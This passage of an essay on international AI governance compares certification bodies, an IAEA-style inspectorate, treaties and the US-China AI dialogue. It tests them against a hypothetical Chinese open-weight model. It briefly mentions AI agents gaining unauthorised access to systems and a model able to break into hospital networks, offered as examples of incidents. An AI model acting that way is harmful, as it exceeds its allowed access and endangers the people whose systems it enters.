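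The proposal borrows from existing organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ban an airline, but the FAA can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country falls short of ICAO standards. Similarly, the International Maritime Organization audits its member states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that doesn't comply.

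The third model, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), sets rules against money laundering. It checks what a country's laws say and whether they achieve 11 desired outcomes, and it puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

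Trager and colleagues also cite *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to work. Countries may be more willing to sign trade treaties they already want to obey, so this doesn't prove that adding a trade ban to an AI treaty would make it effective.

An advantage of certifying countries rather than companies is that no foreign inspector needs to visit Heron's developer. Trager and colleagues worry that countries with weaker AI industries might use an international body to learn secrets, as some are believed to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The IAIO would mostly deal with national regulators, who could keep the weights and training methods within the country.

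### Objections to certification

A good regulator can still approve a dangerous product, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX, so Australia would learn little about Heron itself from a certificate for the United States.

Certification also wouldn't guarantee that Heron needed only one audit. Many countries treat ICAO standards as a minimum and add their own requirements, and Germany could do the same with IAIO standards. Trager and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement at the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body for electrical goods, whose members check one another's assessors and are not allowed to repeat tests. The IAIO would need a similar rule to spare Heron's developer a second audit, and a country with security worries would probably want an exception.

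The trade ban would be much harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Airport staff can see which airline has landed, but a customs officer can't see that a German company designed its washing machine with help from a Chinese model. The company would have to keep records of every model used in its supply chain, as timber companies do for certified wood. Chinese open models already have a large share of business use, so many companies would have to remove models they rely on. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to evolve. Countries could also challenge a ban under WTO rules.

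The United States might fail to meet the plan's requirements. It has no federal audit law, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. If the United States did fail, members would have to ban American models, including those their own banks and hospitals use every day. Japan and Germany probably wouldn't do that. The threat of a ban is believable against a small country but much less so against the country with most of the leading developers, which weakens the design.

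The plan also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues would begin with civilian AI partly because arms control has progressed slowly, and they argue that rules for companies could later influence military practice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exemptions like the EU's for military and national security systems across its sample, and notes that the separate rules for such systems are often unpublished.

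### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence*, a May 2023 post, that the world would probably need an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI projects. The body would inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards and restrict deployment. Individual countries would still decide other matters, such as what an AI is allowed to say.

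A single international agency would remove most duplicate auditing, since its members could all rely on one audit of each model. Countries without their own experts would get the same findings as everyone else. But any danger the agency missed would affect every member, and spies would have a strong reason to seek jobs there because its staff would visit every leading developer.

Enforcement would be difficult. The IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency that relied on the Council could therefore do little if either country refused an inspection. The agency could publish the refusal, and other countries could restrict trade in response, but that is much the same remedy the IAIO's members would use.

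Powerful countries would also demand influence before joining. The IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten countries that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI might persuade the United States and China to take part, but it would let them supervise inspections of their own companies.

### Looser arrangements and binding treaties

The ten-member network of AI institutes already exists, and its joint tests have helped members compare methods. It cannot require a developer to submit a model or a member to accept a result. An Australian parliamentary committee has suggested that Australia rely on the network, but for that to work, members would have to agree on a common report and find a way to check one another's competence.

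In 2026 Altman called for a forum led by the United States. A forum is easier to set up than an agency because governments can compare rules and negotiate common ones while keeping their own inspectors. American leadership could bring in the companies whose models governments want to test. It could also worry allies, because the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold their newest models from UK AISI.

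AI governance also came up at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. The G7 is a plausible place to start, since it created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 and the task force's rules later spread to most of the world. Its members include the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and the largest EU economies, but not China, India or Australia.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty covering models above a compute threshold. Members would have to audit the models and their developers' security and governance. The network of AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network now exchanges methods, so the treaty would turn it into a regulator that could act before models are released.

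The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025, under which member countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Heron, at 3 × 10^26, is 300 times that limit, and the EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times the limit. Members couldn't lawfully allow Heron to be trained, so it would never reach a pre-deployment audit. A treaty like this depends on finding undeclared data centres, which inspectors can't yet do reliably, and on the United States and China giving up models they are racing to build. Its supporters think superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so they consider the limit worthwhile even if it requires large sacrifices. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that audits can catch it, will find those sacrifices much too great.

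### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China had their first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the end of the visit, each government published its own account.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage from each government's statement, and neither passage mentions testing. The White House said on 25 September that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and had agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) China's State Council described the same two arrangements the next day, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

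Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference is minor, but it shows why the two accounts should be read separately.

American officials then described the plans in more detail. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported on the American plan for the incident channel. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

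Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

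Bessent also told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA points out that no written statement after the talks included this. It is unclear whether the dialogue's formal session, planned for November, took place.

So by December the written agreement covered general discussion and incidents, but not testing before release, which an American official expected to discuss. Even if that discussion happens, the two countries could exchange best practices without inspecting each other's models or accepting each other's results. American officials might explain how they test for hacking ability without showing China any test questions or saying how Heron scored.

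The incident channel will also require a lot of domestic work in both countries. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The channel is of no use while a company keeps an incident secret, as OpenAI did for about three months after the Medicare breach.

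Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would lead to fewer calls, but it might exclude a break-in like the one in Australia, which could be an early warning.

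Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September result. He argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to give anything away. His argument seems right about inspections but applies less to general testing methods, which could make both countries safer without revealing how either trains its models.

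### One Chinese open-weight model under three designs

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained Kestrel, a model about as good at hacking as Heron. The company plans to sell access to Kestrel in Germany and the United States and, on the same day, to publish the weights for anyone to download.

| Design | Who tests Kestrel before publication | Whose result counts | What can be done once the weights are public |
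|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO, with China certified | Chinese regulators | China's, though members may add requirements | The IAIO can review China's certificate |
| IAIO, with China outside | Nobody the members rely on | None; members ban Kestrel because of its origin | Members can act against companies that sell products built on it |
| Inspectorate, with China a member | International inspectors | The agency's | The agency can warn members and demand changes to later models |
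| Network of AI institutes | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers | Each institute advises its own government | Members can share tests and restrict commercial use separately |

If China has an IAIO certificate, its officials examine Kestrel in Hangzhou and Germany accepts their work. China's existing review mostly covers content, so the IAIO would have to require tests for hacking and biological weapons before certifying China. If the Chinese officials made a mistake, the IAIO could suspend the certificate, which might improve the next review but would not correct the review of Kestrel.

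China might well stay out. Members would then ban Kestrel's paid service and any product built on it, without knowing whether the model was dangerous. The ban would mainly affect users who obey it, such as a German bank, and they are the least likely to misuse the model. A criminal in Germany could still download the weights for free.

The promise of chips probably wouldn't persuade China to join either. The United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. WGCU reports that Trump said afterwards he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. China has little reason to seek a certificate if it expects the restrictions to continue anyway.

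In theory, the central inspectorate would handle Kestrel best, because its inspectors would see the model before its weights became public. This would work only if China let the inspectors in and delayed publication when they found a problem. If China refused, other countries would again have to judge Kestrel after its release.

The network has no Chinese member, so its institutes would probably first see Kestrel when it was released publicly. They would not need permission to test it. All ten could download the weights that day, switch off the safeguards and divide the work, with one institute testing the model's abilities in hacking and another in biology. They would get fuller access than many evaluators now get to closed American models, but too late to prevent the release.

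Suppose they found that Kestrel could break into hospital networks. The European Commission could seek a recall, and hosting sites could remove the file. But if 100,000 people had already downloaded it and 99% deleted their copies, 1,000 people would still have the model, and any of them could upload it again. The most useful response might be to tell hospitals which flaws Kestrel could exploit, so they could fix them. MacCarthy's plan for hosting sites to accept only certified models would help more, because it would apply before most people could download the file.

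None of the designs can undo the release, so the most valuable check would happen in China before the company published the weights. Even without inspections, the dialogue could help if American and Chinese experts agreed on a few tests for severe dangers, which China could then add to its existing review and run itself. Americans would have to take the results largely on trust, but China has its own reason to want such tests, since criminals could also use Kestrel against Chinese hospitals.

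### A few allies or many countries

Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the International AI Organization (IAIO) and use their trade rules to encourage others to join. If the founders were allies, they could agree on standards sooner and would be more willing to share sensitive findings.

Whether others followed would depend partly on how much the founders buy. Suppose a country's AI exports are worth V a year, a share s of them goes to members, and meeting the standards costs C a year. If it can't sell those exports elsewhere, it gains by joining when:

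sV > C

If a country has exports of $10 billion and joining would cost it $2 billion, it gains by joining only if members buy more than 20% of those exports. If they bought 15%, the country would lose $1.5 billion by staying out but save $2 billion, so it would not join. If more countries joined and the share rose to 25%, it would lose $2.5 billion by staying out and would have a reason to join. The first few members therefore matter a great deal, and a club without the United States might never become large enough to attract others.

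By the same calculation, a trade ban would have little effect on a company that gives its models away, such as Kestrel's developer, which may earn almost nothing abroad. China's government would also consider political drawbacks, such as having to admit foreign assessors.

The ban could also hurt companies in countries that import AI. Kenya has no frontier developer to protect, but if a software company in Nairobi built an accounting program on Kestrel because it was free, the company couldn't sell that program in Germany. Roytburg reports that China is courting other countries with open-source AI. A club that required those countries to give up these models and offered nothing in return would make China's offer more attractive.

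The club could offer testing to its members. Under the IAIO plan, the organisation could monitor companies directly for countries that wanted it to. If 100 countries equally shared the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress recommends for CAISI, each would pay $840,000. Each could then read full reports on the models its citizens use. Few countries could produce such reports alone. Some would struggle to find even $840,000, so richer members could pay more.

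Importing countries would also want a vote. If each country had one, the many importers could outvote the few countries with frontier developers, and the United States might leave. If votes depended on GDP, Kenya would have almost no influence over rules that affected its companies. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic groups. An AI body could similarly divide its votes equally between countries with and without frontier developers, and require a majority of each group to change the standards. That would slow changes, so the body would need a faster procedure for updating the tests.

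A small group of allies could begin by sharing audit reports, which requires neither a treaty nor a trade ban, and could include importing countries in the discussions from the start. A trade ban could wait until members had agreed on tests and the United States had a law that could satisfy them. Talks with China could continue separately, because even a large group could not control whether Chinese companies published their models.
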